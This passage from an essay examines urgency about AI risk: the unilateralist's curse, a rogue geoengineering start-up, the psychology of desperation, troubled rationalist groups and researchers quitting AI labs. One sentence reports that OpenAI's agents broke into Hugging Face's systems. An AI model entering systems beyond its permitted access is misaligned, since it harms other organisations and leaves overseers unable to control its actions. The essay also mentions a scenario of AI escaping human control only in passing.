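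| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

The last column matches an example in the paper, where the harm equals one standard deviation of people's errors. Four people are then enough to make the chance about even.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. The unilateralist's curse resembles the optimizer's curse, but involves many people assessing one project, rather than one person assessing many. Someone with a bold idea that nobody else is pursuing should therefore ask whether others considered it and decided against it. 80,000 Hours suggests finding out why more experienced people haven't pursued it, since they may know of a flaw or an earlier failed attempt.

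In practice, people's errors are rarely independent. If the twenty people belong to five groups whose members always agree, they make only five separate judgements, and the chance that someone takes the harmful action falls from 64% to 23%. But a person who checks an idea with others in the same group learns nothing, because they would all share any mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become reluctant enough to act alone that the group no longer leans towards action. They describe three ways to do this:

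- People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is difficult if they don't know who else could act, or if the evidence is itself dangerous.
- A person can correct their own estimate by assuming that they are the most optimistic member of the group. In the paper's example, where the true values of actions and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1, two people should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four people only on estimates above 1.
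- People can keep their own opinion but let the group decide, by following existing laws, holding a majority vote or imagining how such a vote would go.

American microbiologists took the last approach in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

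Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the twenty people decide, cuts the chance of the harmful action from 64% to 5%. A majority vote would approve it less than once in a billion times if their mistakes are independent, but much more often if they share mistakes.

80,000 Hours recommends a stricter rule. A person should discuss the project with informed people in the field and drop it if a significant minority still expect it to do significant harm. If colleagues merely think the project is useless, that is not much of a reason to stop.

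### When the group is wrong

Deferring to others can block good projects that are unpopular. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding or promotion, and that making conformity a general principle would slow progress further. It lists people who did great good by acting alone, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false.

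Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. They also suggest that scholars in past centuries were far too deferential, so the unilateralist's curse may have done some good by counteracting this. They think the curse is more dangerous in modern science, which rewards originality.

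Several of the post's examples don't fit the model. As one commenter pointed out, the curse assumes that everybody is trying to serve the common good, and the slaveholders whom Tubman defied were not. Petrov's independence helped prevent an irreversible act. The doctor Ignaz Semmelweis had colleagues wash their hands on his own unit, a small, reversible trial with results that anyone could count. 80,000 Hours draws a different lesson from him, because although infections plummeted, the hospital abandoned handwashing after miscommunications and quarrels, and thousands of patients died. These examples are good evidence for independent thinking and for disobeying unjust authorities, but much weaker evidence for taking an irreversible risk on behalf of people who also mean well.

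How often deference blocks a good project depends on how many objections it takes to stop one. Suppose a project is good, and each of twenty informed people has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. Requiring majority approval blocks it about 0.3% of the time. Stopping when five people object blocks it 37% of the time, and letting any one person veto it blocks it 99% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count a lone veto as another form of the curse, because the most pessimistic person then decides for everyone. 80,000 Hours' stricter rule makes sense where the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit, but it would be a poor one for ordinary research.

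A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A group needs members who form their own opinions, because agreement among people who reasoned separately is strong evidence. But the members don't each have to act on their own conclusions.

### The claim that nothing can get worse

Someone who expects doom may answer that a project can't make things worse if everyone is going to die anyway. Let q be humanity's chance of survival without the project. Let a be the chance that the project saves humanity if it would otherwise have died out, and h the chance that it destroys humanity if it would otherwise have survived. The project changes the overall chance of survival by

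(1 − q) × a − q × h

The harmful term disappears only if q is zero. Otherwise, the project improves the odds only if h is less than (1 − q)/q times a.

| Chance of survival without the project (q) | How many times as large as a the chance of ruin can be before the project lowers the odds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

Pessimists are therefore right that bad odds justify accepting more danger. But a project's chance of saving a doomed world is usually tiny, so even a small chance of ruin can outweigh it. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of survival, and a project has a one in a thousand chance of saving a world that would otherwise be doomed. The project does more harm than good if its chance of ruining a world that would otherwise survive is above 0.9%. Few people could rule out a risk that high for an aggressive political scheme.

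The unilateralist's curse makes bold projects even more dangerous. Suppose that twenty people could each take an action that would halve a 10% chance of human survival, and that each independently has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. If repeating the action does no further damage, the chance of survival falls by an average of 3.2 percentage points, or about a third, even though all twenty people want humanity to survive.

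A bold project can also damage other projects. Suppose 50 projects each have an independent 0.2% chance of saving humanity, for a combined chance of 9.5%. Somebody adds a bolder project with a 1% chance, but its methods cause a scandal that cuts each of the other projects' chances by a fifth. The overall chance falls to 8.6%. The founder compares 1% with 0.2% and sees an improvement, because the loss falls on other people's work. Yudkowsky warned of this kind of harm from desperate schemes.

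Even if human extinction were certain, some projects would still be wrong to pursue. If humanity were sure to die out in twenty years, a project that made this happen a year sooner would deprive more than eight billion people of a year of life each.

### Make Sunsets

Outside AI, someone gave slow progress as the reason for acting alone on solar geoengineering. The best-known method is to release sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight. Volcanoes show that this cools the planet. In the year after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world was about half a degree Celsius cooler. But large-scale use could weaken the monsoons that billions of people depend on.

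In April 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Baja California, Mexico. Mexico News Daily reports that he had bought a weather balloon on Amazon and burned sulphur to make the gas. A Mexican official told C2G, a group that works on the governance of climate-altering technologies, that nobody had asked the federal, state or municipal government for a permit. Iseman later cofounded Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" to pay for more balloons.

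In Michigan Public's *Startups want to cool Earth by reflecting sunlight* (2024), Iseman said of existing climate policy, "What we have done has not worked." He told Miller, in *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, that he was acting in an emergency and that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it." Miller writes that even people who oppose Iseman's methods agree that governments are doing too little. Critics of Make Sunsets can accept that progress is too slow and dispute only whether this justifies the balloons.

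The balloons have had almost no physical effect. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* reports that the company told the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2025 that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide in total. Pinatubo released at least 15 million tons. In *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*, Iseman told Inside Climate News that the largest balloons held under two kilograms, and that a flight from San Francisco to New York emits over six. The first launch also produced little useful knowledge, because nobody monitored or recovered the balloons.

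The political effects were larger. On 13 January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would not permit solar geoengineering experiments in the country (Conacyt, *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México*, 2023). A few balloons had helped bring about a ban on all such experiments, including careful ones. Poulin reports that researchers and environmentalists mostly oppose the company because they think it makes more responsible research look illegitimate.

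Make Sunsets caused only some of the field's troubles. Harvard researchers, who planned to release a small amount of chalk from a balloon, had to abandon a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous and environmental groups objected, and they ended the project in 2024. The same year, University of Washington researchers sprayed salt particles from an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The city council learned of the test only when The New York Times reported it, and voted unanimously to stop it. The Washington team had scientific expertise that Make Sunsets lacked, but it still lost its site because it had not consulted locally.

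Some people defend parts of what Iseman did or doubt that it matters much. Clark (2025), a Harvard philosopher, examined common arguments against selling cooling credits and found two of them unpersuasive. David Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer, told Inside Climate News that he worried more about somebody releasing tons of material, because no rules would stop them. The launches have at least drawn attention to that lack of rules. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature. If so, the danger of someone acting alone comes mainly from governments, as in Bostrom and colleagues' example of the twenty countries.

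Iseman continued in California and Nevada, where he reports his launches to federal agencies, and was still releasing balloons in February 2026. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) says the company had 13 months of cash left that December. After more than four years, the company has not measurably cooled the planet or physically harmed it. Its clearest result is that a government decided to forbid the research.

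### Bold projects that are safe to try

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds geoengineering research under rules meant to keep experiments from making things worse. An outdoor experiment must be limited in size, and its effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Before an experiment begins, ARIA publishes an independent assessment of its environmental impact, and the researchers must consult people who live nearby. An independent committee advises ARIA, but the chief executive makes the final decision on funding (ARIA, 2025), so the committee cannot block an experiment.

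These rules apply fairly well to career projects. Being able to undo an action matters more than starting small, as Austin's two dozen rabbits show. Dalton and Vollmer note in a talk on accidental harm that a scientist can retract a mistaken finding, but that some mistakes are much harder to fix. Nobody can withdraw a dangerous idea once it has spread, and a media campaign leaves the public with a lasting first impression of a field. 80,000 Hours also warns against growing quickly, because a founder who has hired too many people can only shrink the organisation by firing some of them.

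A small trial doesn't prove that a large version would be safe. Sulphur particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a few balloons have no lasting effect. But if the world relied on such particles for decades while greenhouse gases built up, stopping suddenly would cause years of warming at once. The false sense of security Kulveit describes would also appear only after governments had begun to trust the certificates.

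A trial helps more when it is more likely to reveal harm early enough to stop the project. Suppose a project has a 70% chance of doing 30 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 21 − 30 = −9, so nobody should start it at full scale. Now suppose a trial uses up one unit of value, detects a harmful project 80% of the time, and never rejects a good one. Running the trial first raises the expected value to 21 − 6 − 1 = 14. If the trial detects harm only 20% of the time, the expected value is still negative, at −4. This project is worth attempting only if the trial would catch more than a third of harmful projects.

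The founder also has to stop if the trial goes badly, which is easier if they decide beforehand what result would end the project and set a date to check. Iseman said that once Make Sunsets was profitable, its "runway is infinite", but a founder whose company never runs out of money has no natural point at which to ask whether it should continue. Outside advisers can help, especially people who expected the project to fail and have nothing to gain from its survival.

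Even someone who expects AGI very soon usually has time to show a plan to ten informed people, which takes weeks rather than years, though someone in a hurry will be tempted to skip it. 80,000 Hours generally recommends working in a field for one to three years before leading a high-stakes project, but it accepts that some people had to act sooner in an emergency like Covid-19.

Work on an eccentric theory of alignment passes these tests easily if the researcher shows dangerous-looking results to a few trusted colleagues before publishing them and has agreed in advance when to give up. A campaigner who wants to persuade a government to adopt an untested AI safety standard needs far more advice before starting, even if the campaign is more likely to succeed than the research.

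## How does urgency affect judgement and health?

A founder in a hurry may skip the advice that would have exposed a project's flaws. Psychologists have studied related effects of urgency: what people support when they expect the world to end, how they gamble when a safe choice won't meet their needs, and how well they work under time pressure. Hardly any of this research involved people who work on existential risk, so the best evidence about them comes from their own accounts.

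### Expecting the end of the world

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people. They then ran a preregistered survey of 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, two kinds of Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that about 29% agreed the world would end in their lifetime.

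In the questionnaire, respondents said how near they thought the end of the world was, whether humans would cause it, whether God or another supernatural force would, how much influence they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each respondent then considered one randomly assigned type of global risk, such as environmental or technological risk. They rated its severity and said how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions were spending 10% of the country's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

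People who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action, while those who expected God to cause it were less supportive. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), beliefs about the end accounted for about 15% of the variation in perceived severity of the risks and about 16% of the variation in risk tolerance. The first figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, which is fairly strong for a survey of attitudes but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

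Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone within ten years believes that the end is near and that humans will cause it. Someone who changes careers to prevent it presumably also believes they have some influence over it. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* quotes Billet as saying that people who feel such control are more willing to accept dramatic interventions by governments. Based on these results, AI safety researchers would be among the people most likely to favour drastic measures.

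But a survey like this can't show that expecting the end makes anyone more extreme. Someone already alarmed by nuclear weapons may conclude from them that the end is near, or some other trait might produce both attitudes. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, but they could not control for everything. Endorsing martial law in a questionnaire also requires none of the major sacrifices that come with leaving a degree or a job.

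Even if the belief causes the support, the support isn't necessarily a mistake, because a person with good evidence that a catastrophe is near has good reason to accept greater sacrifices to prevent it.

Expecting the end of the world can also comfort people. Respondents who thought it would turn out well tolerated more risk, but they also supported extreme action more, which surprised the researchers. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a part to play, and that a utopia will follow, can bear threats that distress others. Some people who work on AI hold a secular version of this belief, in which a safe superintelligence brings enormous benefits.

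### Gambling when the safe choice isn't enough

Risk-sensitivity theory predicts that people and animals will choose riskier options when safer ones are unlikely to meet their needs. Mishra and Lalumière (2010), in *You can't always get what you want*, tested this on 115 young men and women. Participants avoided risk when their need was low and sought it when their need was high. This held whether they had read about the odds or learned them by trying the options.

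*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 1,000 adults played a game and stole more when they were below a certain number of points. Players lost money for every round they spent below this threshold. They could work alone for no gain, cooperate for a small gain, or try to steal. In the early versions, a theft was equally likely to gain 20 points or lose 40, so it lost ten on average. In the first experiment, the odds that a player would steal were still about 2.6 times as high below the threshold as above it.

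The stealing also affected the other players. Trust was lower in games where more people had fallen below the threshold, and people with less trust tended to stop cooperating and work alone. If people on a desperate project use up a field's money or reputation, their colleagues may also become less willing to cooperate. The theory predicts that people with nothing left to lose will ignore the size of a punishment, but these players seemed to take some notice of it. Rules and penalties may therefore restrain even people who feel desperate.

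Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. De Courson and colleagues questioned 472 British and French adults about once a month for a year. Each time, they offered seven imaginary choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a certain sum, from €100 to €700. Taking more than four of the gambles meant turning down a certain sum that was worth more than the gamble on average. Participants did this in 6% of all responses, but in 12% of those from people who felt least secure about their homes, jobs and basic needs. Refusing every gamble was also more common in this group, at 24% compared with 17%.

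This fits the idea of a desperation threshold, with cautious people just above it and gamblers below. The theory predicts that people take fewer risks as they get poorer, then more at the very bottom. But this pattern appeared clearly only when the researchers measured how insecure people felt, and only in one of their two statistical models. The pattern was unclear when they compared people's incomes with their rent and bills. Feelings might predict risk-taking better because people know their own finances better than a researcher does. De Courson and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who is panicking for another reason might both gamble more and describe their finances as worse.

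Mice did the opposite. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011) offered mice two levers. One always gave a small drop of sugar water, and the other gave a drop eight times as large one time in eight. Mice with plenty to eat and drink had no preference. Hungry or thirsty mice chose the safe lever more often, but this preference faded during the session as they drank.

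Leblond and colleagues concluded that their results falsify the foraging rule, but that follows only if being hungry is the same as being below the threshold. A hungry mouse that can survive on small drops has good reason to take them, so a defender of the rule could accept the result. Their deeper objection is that an animal may be unable to tell whether the safe option will be enough. This applies at least as well to people trying to make AI safe, who don't know how much progress they need.

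Even people who can see the threshold may respond badly to it. Wyszynski and Diederich (2022), in *Keep your budget together! Investigating determinants on risky decision-making about losses*, gave 43 students a budget of 5,600 points. In each of about a hundred trials, the students could accept a certain loss or gamble, usually with the same average result. In some rounds, they earned nothing unless they finished with at least 2,800 or 3,600 points. The sizes of the losses imply that a student who always accepted the certain loss would have finished with roughly 3,000.

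| Points needed | What playing safe achieves | Better choice | How often students gambled | Rounds that missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 3,000 points | Neither, on average | 58.1% | – |
| 2,800 | Enough | Play safe | 59.9% | 10.5% |
| 3,600 | Too little | Gamble | 62.6% | 98.8% |

Wyszynski and Diederich count this as support for the theory, because the students gambled more when they needed more. But the differences are tiny. When the students needed 3,600 points, they should have gambled at every chance, although even that would have worked only a few times in a hundred. They should almost never have gambled when they needed 2,800, yet they gambled slightly more than with no target, and so sometimes lost rewards they could easily have kept. Only about one in six gambled noticeably more or less after getting halfway to the limit.

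Taking more risk when behind can be rational, so a person's boldness does not show that urgency has distorted their judgement. They are more likely to be wrong about how far behind they are. The students had at most three seconds for each choice, but they could see their target and their remaining points on a screen. A safety researcher has far longer to think but can see neither number. If the field is in fact ahead, a wider spread of outcomes lowers its chance of success.

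### Hurried decisions and deadlines

Wyszynski and Diederich also varied how long the students had to choose. Students with one second gambled about as often as those with three, but the wording affected them more. With one second, they gambled 67% of the time when the certain option appeared as a loss and 54% when the same option appeared as points kept, a gap of 13 percentage points. With three seconds, the gap was 8 points.

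People can describe the risk from AI in both ways too. "A 90% chance of extinction" and "a 10% chance of survival" are the same forecast, but the first may make a gamble seem more attractive. Someone can check for this by restating the choice the other way and seeing whether they still want the same job. It is unknown whether feeling that only three years are left has the same effect as having one second to press a button, and a person choosing a career does have time to think it over.

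Some well-known findings about time pressure have failed to replicate. Two experiments with 72 people each had found that people cheat more when rushed, which suggested that honesty takes time. The first of the two replications in *Does Honesty Require Time?* tested 428 people and found no effect. Its data were about 16 times as likely if time pressure makes no difference as if it does. This is some evidence that hurry alone does not make people dishonest.

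Urgency may draw people towards small tasks and away from ambitious projects. In five experiments reported in *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu et al., 2018), people became more likely to choose a task with a lower reward if it seemed about to expire, even when the deadline gave them no good reason to do it first. For someone worried about AI, that task might be replying to this week's news or applying for a fellowship that closes on Friday. A person who keeps choosing such tasks will put off an ambitious project indefinitely. If the effect carries over to careers, urgency could lead people to take on too few high-variance projects rather than too many.

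Deadlines don't reliably make people productive either. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people who had three weeks to proofread three texts did best when the experimenters gave them evenly spaced deadlines. Hyndman and Bisin (*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, 2025) repeated the experiment with 124 people and found deadlines made almost no difference to performance. They had to reconstruct the procedure because Ariely and Wertenbroch no longer had the instructions, but a nearly identical experiment with 120 people the year before had given the same result. About nine in ten of the people who could set their own deadlines did so, which suggests people expect deadlines to help.

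Deadlines sometimes do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment that paid people $95 to study for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% finished when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they also had to meet weekly targets. In Hyndman and Bisin's own earlier work, people with strict deadlines put off the task until late and then found it harder than they had expected. Someone who starts a long-shot project two years before they expect AGI could easily do the same, and they would have no time to recover if the work turned out to be twice as hard as they expected.

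### Burnout and the right pace

Some people find urgency invigorating at first. Mike Blume was unemployed and depressed when he moved into Benton House, an early group house for rationalists, the community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. He told Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), that on tired mornings he got out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. His mood improved and he learned to program, but he doubts that anyone can live like that forever, because "you burn out on it eventually." He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health.

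Yudkowsky made a similar effort deliberately. In "Death With Dignity", he recalled fighting hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, borrowing against his future and burning himself out to some degree. He didn't regret this, but by 2022 he thought the odds were far worse and was letting himself try a little less hard.

His choice makes sense on the logistic success curve, where sacrificing health achieves much more near the middle than near the bottom, although his own measure of dignity would give equal credit in both places. People close to despair therefore have a weaker case for exhausting themselves than people who think the outcome could go either way, though despair may feel like the stronger reason.

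Overwork can also lead to lost working time. Suppose someone gets 50% more done by working evenings and weekends, but needs a year off after two years. By the end of the third year, they have done the same amount of work as a colleague who kept normal hours. They will have done more only if the deadline arrives before the end of that year, and they will fall behind if they return with less energy than before.

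In a 2015 essay, Nate Soares advised people to detach their mood from the state of the world. He argued that grimness is useful as a response to nearby trouble, which a person can often do something about within days. The state of the world barely changes from day to day, so a mood that tracked it would stay grim for years and help nobody. Soares has since become one of the best-known people predicting extinction, so the advice does not depend on thinking that things will turn out well. He based it on experience, not data, and some people may find it much harder to follow than he does.

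Around his 29th birthday in 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, considered how much urgency to feel. He decided to plan as if he had four years, fewer than he expected, before AGI came close enough to change what he should be doing, and another three before AI transformed the world beyond recognition. He compared his position to that of an American student starting a four-year degree. Each month is about 2% of the student's total time, so it is worth using well, but there is still time to explore.

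He planned to put about 70% of his effort into his current research and 20% into learning things with no immediate use, and to spend a little time preparing for the final years. He had felt exhausted and rushed for much of the previous year, and guessed that this had made him less productive. Like the programmers who misjudged how much AI was helping them, he could have been wrong about his own output. His four years end in 2027, and someone making the same plan now might well choose a shorter period. But even with a two-year plan, a person who is worn out after six months will waste most of the two years.

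All of these people had work they believed in and much control over their hours. Brennan describes others who think AI will soon kill everyone but lack the skills or the health to get a job preventing it. Some are rejected repeatedly, or move between small grants and badly run nonprofits. Advice about pace helps them little. Brennan wants the community to be honest about how few people will find such jobs, and to stop treating lives spent on other things as pointless.

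### Groups that turned inward

Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with several troubled groups in the rationalist community. One was Leverage Research, which aimed to transform psychology and the world. Its staff developed a theory of how beliefs and goals fit together, and used it to "debug" one another in sessions that could last hours. Some came to believe that harmful mental processes could pass from person to person. At first they called these "demons" as a metaphor, but over time many began to take the occult literally. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought each other with rituals.

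In an account published in 2021, former staff member Zoe Curzi wrote that the plan for saving the world depended on young employees remaking themselves into people of extraordinary ability, and that the experience left her with lasting psychological harm. Brennan's essay suggests how urgency contributes to such a plan. People who believe their depression or poor concentration is stopping them from preventing human extinction will do almost anything to fix it. They may submit to treatment they would refuse if only their own happiness were at stake.

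The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, benefited from a similar calculation. He persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve wonders once he stopped being depressed. On that assumption, curing him was worth any amount of their time and money. The case for a long shot also uses an enormous benefit to justify any sacrifice, but here the person who promised the benefit also received the followers' time and money.

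High stakes can't be the whole explanation, because groups with equally grand aims turned out very differently. Blume and his housemates at Benton House thought the future depended on them, but they spent their time learning to drive, finding jobs and writing. Within Leverage, the team that developed a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while the teams that spent their days examining each other's minds did not. Brennan concludes that groups do better when they have a practical goal that they can visibly fail to reach.

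Isolation seems to have mattered too. Leverage's researchers lived together, dated each other and relied on the organisation for meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis. Its teams kept their work secret even from one another, so the healthier ones could not correct the rest. The role of authority varied more. Black Lotus had a dominant leader. When a follower objected to his behaviour, he would ask several others for their views and send one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Former members of Leverage said that no single person was to blame for what happened there, and that in the worst teams everyone was both victim and perpetrator.

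Ten interviews are too few to separate these causes, and one interviewee suspected that rationalist groups are no more troubled than others, just more interesting to read about. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen troubled groups, whereas more than a thousand people were working on AI safety by 2025, many of whom expected AGI soon. Urgency seems to have made people willing to sacrifice more for a group's approval, while isolation cut them off from friends who might have told them they were sacrificing too much.

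One of Brennan's interviewees observed that people who can afford to leave a group are better able to resist mistreatment. Savings and outside qualifications therefore have a value that estimates of career capital seldom include. Someone who gives up a degree, moves into a project's shared house and depends on it for a visa or a salary takes on a risk unrelated to whether the project's idea is sound. Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to have several friends outside the community.

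### Violence

The worst case is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists named after a blogger known as Ziz. Brennan reports six violent deaths connected with them. Members are accused of attacking their landlord, Curtis Lind, with a sword in California in 2022. Lind survived but was killed in January 2025, when he was the main witness against several of them. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with the murder. Ian Leslie, in his newsletter The Ruffian, adds that a Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a gunfight in Vermont, and that another member's parents were found shot dead at home in Pennsylvania.

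Brennan thinks the violence followed from the group's beliefs, chiefly an obscure version of decision theory under which a person should always escalate when threatened. That rule would apply equally if AGI were a century away. Close control by a leader was not always necessary either, since Snyder seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog. Brennan says this account is speculative because the group has no former members to interview.

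The fear of extinction probably contributed in a less direct way. An interviewee who knew about the group said this fear gave members a story in which every action had great meaning. Small matters then seemed as important as huge ones, so a gunfight with the police could feel like an argument about the dishes.

Fear of AI was more directly involved in an incident in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors because of a reported threat. The threat involved a former member of Stop AI, a protest group that expects AGI to cause extinction. The group said he had renounced its commitment to nonviolence, and that it had feared he might get a weapon. No attack happened that day. The other members shared his view of the danger and its urgency, but they treated him as a threat and raised the alarm.

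Brennan advises believing a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, and being especially wary if it concludes that hurting people is acceptable or that nothing else matters. The eight-premise argument for the riskier path is a chain of this kind. Brennan also suggests that people decide in advance that they will never do some things, such as murder, however good the argument for doing them seems. People are better placed to make that list before joining an urgent project than in the middle of one.

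## What have people done, and how has it turned out?

People respond to urgency about existential risk by changing jobs, protesting or starting organisations, and some have done so publicly enough for others to see what followed. Very few people, by comparison, respond with violence.

### Leaving an AI company

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. According to Stanciuc, he planned to leave the industry. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves to build AI that improves itself. PBS (2026) reported his complaint that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety.

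Coxon's post had 169 million views within a week (Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Some lawmakers demanded that Congress act (International Business Times, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030*). The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so sure after six weeks in the job, though Coxon's three years at the two companies partly answer this. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about it.

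OpenAI and Anthropic continued their work. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August (Fortune, 2026). Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic did so in November.

Coxon's absence can hardly have slowed anything down. If a company with 1,000 researchers takes three months to replace one of them, its research falls about two hours behind. Almost all the value of his resignation therefore lies in the attention it attracted, which no one could have counted on. CNN (2026) reported that several well-known AI staff had quit within days of each other that February. One of them, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig, explained in The New York Times that she objected to the company's advertising strategy. A public resignation is a high-variance bet that usually achieves little, occasionally reaches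 millions of people, and seldom does much harm.

David Robinson quit OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted the kind of rigour that nuclear power plants require. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. It had already paused training of its most capable models in September, so the essay cannot have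 caused that pause.

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on others to follow, in an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". The effect of such a call depends heavily on who answers it. If a tenth of a company's researchers left and nobody replaced them, its methods would improve about 5% more slowly in the simple model Cotra used. But the people most likely to listen to Bengio work on safety. If 100 of the safety staff Olson counted at four leading companies left, the companies would lose more than a quarter of those staff but less than 1% of their whole workforce.

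Those 100 people could still do more good elsewhere. METR was so short of qualified applicants that a few dozen experienced people would transform it. But its assessment of Anthropic relied partly on interviews with the company's employees, so outside evaluators also need people inside who understand the danger and are willing to talk about it.

The usual argument for staying is that a competitor will move faster if careful people stop. Coxon said many of his colleagues reasoned this way. The argument is weak for someone in his position, because another pretraining researcher would do much the same work if he left. It is stronger for someone like Robinson, whose replacement might write less candid reports. Even then, the case for staying depends largely on whether managers act on safety staff's findings, for example by delaying dangerous launches. If they don't, a person who stays may mainly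 be lending the company credibility.

Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic, which Holden Karnofsky had joined the year before. People who broadly agree about the risk can make opposite choices. Three months after Coxon's resignation, it is too early to say which choice was better.

### Hunger strikes

In early September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that the company stop trying to build AGI. He fasted for about a month. A few days after he began, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. They asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly that the company would stop developing more advanced models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi ended his strike after a week for medical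 reasons, and Sheremet ended his after a little over two weeks. Neither company did what the strikers asked.

The London demand was modest and clever because it asked each leading company only to promise to stop if the others did. If every company were willing to do this but none had said so, each would believe the others would refuse, and all of them would continue. A company that makes the promise gives up nothing unless its rivals join in, and the promise shows them that an agreement is possible.

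The hunger strikes brought the demands some press coverage. A year later, the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but by then OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The break-in is a much more likely cause than three people fasting. Protests may make an idea familiar long before politicians or executives adopt it, but outsiders would see the same thing if these strikes had achieved nothing.

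The strikers took most of the risk themselves, which makes their strike easier to defend than a project that endangers other people. A month without food can still cause lasting injury or death. Coxon reached far more people by quitting his job, but only someone with a job like his can do that.

### New organisations

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose broad forecasts Ord used as an example, left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) explains that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and wanted to speak more freely. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI dropped the condition and he kept the shares.

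In April 2025 his group published "AI 2027", a detailed story of how AI might escape human control, which reached a large audience. On 30 September 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. A small group of forecasters has gotten people with power to listen, which is more than most new nonprofits manage. It is still unknown whether those people will act on what they heard.

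Anthropic began as a choice of this kind. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted a company that put safety first. They believed that safety researchers needed access to the most advanced models, and that a careful leading company could influence the others. It became one of the most commercially successful start-ups in history. It also employs many safety researchers and publishes much of their work.

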